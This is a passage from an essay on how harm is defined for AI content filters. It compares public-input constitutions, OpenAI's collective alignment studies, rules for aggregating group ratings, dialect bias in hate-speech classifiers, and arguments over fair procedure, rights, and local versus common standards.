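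The formula protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. People who use drugs were probably spread across both groups, where the other participants would easily outvote them. The cut-off had no democratic basis either, because the researchers chose it so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's constitution.

About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The researchers trained one model on each list. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test for social stereotypes and did about as well as the other model on language and math.

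Two of the public's principles conflict when the model is asked for advice about MDMA. One is to avoid responses that give advice on how to carry out unlawful acts, and the other is to choose the response least likely to let a person come to harm "through inaction". Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts, so even after the public cast 38,252 votes, a labeling model would still decide whether the advice is acceptable.

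For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to rank four possible responses to each of between five and 20 prompts. A model applying the company's Model Spec agreed with them about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, then adopted some and deferred or rejected others after an internal review.

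The 80 percent may overstate how well the written rules match public opinion, since the model had already learned from data on human preferences. An average can also hide errors about particular groups. Wu and Bodhwani describe a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, one 80 percent in favor of an option and the other 20 percent. A model that reverses the two groups' views would still predict the overall 50 percent exactly.

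OpenAI also controlled the agenda, because it chose the prompts and made the final decisions. Participants could not raise safer drug use unless a prompt covered it, and they were not asked to approve the finished proposals. OpenAI lists both its choice of prompts and the lack of participant approval as limitations of the study.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, recorded people's reasons by having participants rate and write criteria for a good response to each prompt. The full dataset has about 15 criteria per prompt, many of which contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion requires relevant Islamic context and another rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria, and Hitzig and colleagues say it often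 reflects the biases of dominant perspectives.

The two versions matched the crowd's overall ranking on 75 and 76 percent of pairs of new responses. This supports using a short list, but it also shows that a test of average agreement can miss the loss of minority views.

### Three groups and three texts

All of these procedures need an aggregation rule, a way to turn many judgments into one label. Suppose festivalgoers, parents and people recovering from addiction rate three texts from −10 (very beneficial) to 10 (very harmful). A group objects to any text it rates 5 or higher. Under the weighted rule, the filter weights all groups equally and flags any text with an average rating of 4 or higher.

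| Text | Festivalgoers | Parents | People in recovery | Majority vote | Any group objects | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forum post | −8 | 6 | 2 | Pass | Flag | Pass (0) |
| A joke that addicts never change | 1 | 2 | 10 | Pass | Flag | Flag (4.3) |
| A boast about a night on MDMA | 0 | 5 | 5 | Flag | Flag | Pass (3.3) |

The same nine ratings produce three different filters. Majority vote ignores how badly the joke hurts people in recovery. Weighted harm counts this, and it is the only one of the three rules that lets the post's benefit to festivalgoers offset the parents' objection. But somebody has to compare one group's 10 with another's and choose the weights. If parents count double, the joke's average falls to 3.75 and the filter flags nothing.

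Under the rule "flag if any group objects," which sounds the most inclusive, adding a group can only make the filter stricter, because the new group can add objections but can't cancel existing ones. If each group mistakenly objects to 5 percent of harmless texts, independently of the others, ten groups together will flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, of those texts.

The "any group" rule disadvantages people whose ordinary speech sounds harmful to others. Festivalgoers lose the forum post however strongly they defend it. People can be disadvantaged in the same way because of their dialect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the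 researchers told them it was in this dialect. Under the "any group" rule, Black raters who recognized a tweet as friendly could not overrule a group that misread it.

Majority vote can fail the same people. In the jury study, a standard classifier trained on pooled labels predicted Black raters' judgments less accurately than White raters', with average errors of 1.12 and 0.87 points. The model of individual raters reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60. The errors are grouped by the race of the rater, not the race of the comment's writer, so they don't measure false flags on Black users' posts.

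A team could instead flag a text only when every group objects. Adding groups then makes the filter looser, and people in recovery would have to put up with the joke unless festivalgoers and parents objected too. Varying the rule with the kind of text makes more sense. A team might give more weight to the people a joke targets, and to the people who would lose information if a filter removed a warning.

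### The case for a fair procedure

If people disagree about harm and no one can prove the others wrong, they may find it easier to agree on a fair procedure than on a definition. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whose argument Huang and colleagues summarize, holds that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, using a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage, rather than try to identify the true moral theory and program it into machines. A parent who loses a vote on dosing advice might accept the result because the festivalgoers had no more say than the parents did.

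This argument has only two premises, that people with different views have to share the same filter and that none of them has the authority to decide for the rest. Both can be true even if there is a moral truth.

A fair vote can still produce a bad rule. If most voters wrongly believe that dosing advice causes more overdoses than it prevents, counting their votes equally will not correct the mistake. This is a reason to let experts settle questions of fact, such as what a double-strength tablet does to the body and whether warnings about those tablets attract new users. But toxicologists have no special authority on how to weigh a festivalgoer's safety against a parent's fear that drug use will seem normal. Even on factual questions, experts' choice of which facts matter will reflect some of their own values.

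Rights also limit what a majority may decide, because some interests should not depend on winning a vote. In *Russia: Government Shuts HIV-Prevention Group's Website*, Rick Lines of Harm Reduction International argued that Russia had a duty to protect and promote access to health care, including HIV prevention. On this view, a majority may decide how a forum presents dosing advice but may not keep drug users from lifesaving information. Somebody still has to decide what the right covers. A right to health supports publishing that information, but a parent could appeal to the same right on behalf of a child who might read it.

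### Local choice and a common standard

If each country or deployer sets its own definition of harm, filters could be used to persecute people. In April 2026, Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that a court in Saratov had fined a news agency 500,000 rubles for "LGBT propaganda" because it had reviewed the television series *Heated Rivalry*. A guard that applies any policy it receives could remove such reviews before anyone read them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people could steer their system toward harmful or biased preferences.

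One reply is that a government's rule is not the same as a community's choice. The Andrey Rylkov Foundation and its readers are as local as the court that fined it, and they had no say over what counted as propaganda under the law. Respect for local values is a poor defense of such a law. This reply is weaker where most people support the persecution, and there the better answer is that some rights hold regardless of local opinion. But those rights are difficult to enforce through the technology. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard and change it, so OpenAI cannot stop a censor from using it.

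The opposite objection is that a single standard imposes one culture's view on everyone. Huang and colleagues consulted only Americans and warn that their results are unlikely to reflect the views of other populations. GPT-4's labels matched American judgments of hate speech somewhat better than Singaporean ones. If a company applied a standard drafted by Americans worldwide, people in Singapore could reasonably object that Americans had set it for them.

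Defenders of a common standard can reply that people within a country also disagree, so local control may only replace a foreign majority with a domestic one. A common standard can protect a minority from both. It is also easier to justify if it is narrow. A short list of things that no filter should block, and another of things that no chatbot should help with, would leave jokes, profanity and most talk about drugs to local choice.

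This compromise seems better than either extreme, but it doesn't settle what belongs on the list of things no filter may block. People who see the forum post as health information would include it, but the Moscow court evidently would not. Companies could at least make such decisions easier to contest. Gordon and colleagues propose that companies publish the makeup of their juries, so that outsiders can object to the exclusion of a group much as American lawyers can object to the removal of a juror. For drug warnings, the objection would also have to be quick, since Meta removed the Canberra warning only three days before the festival.
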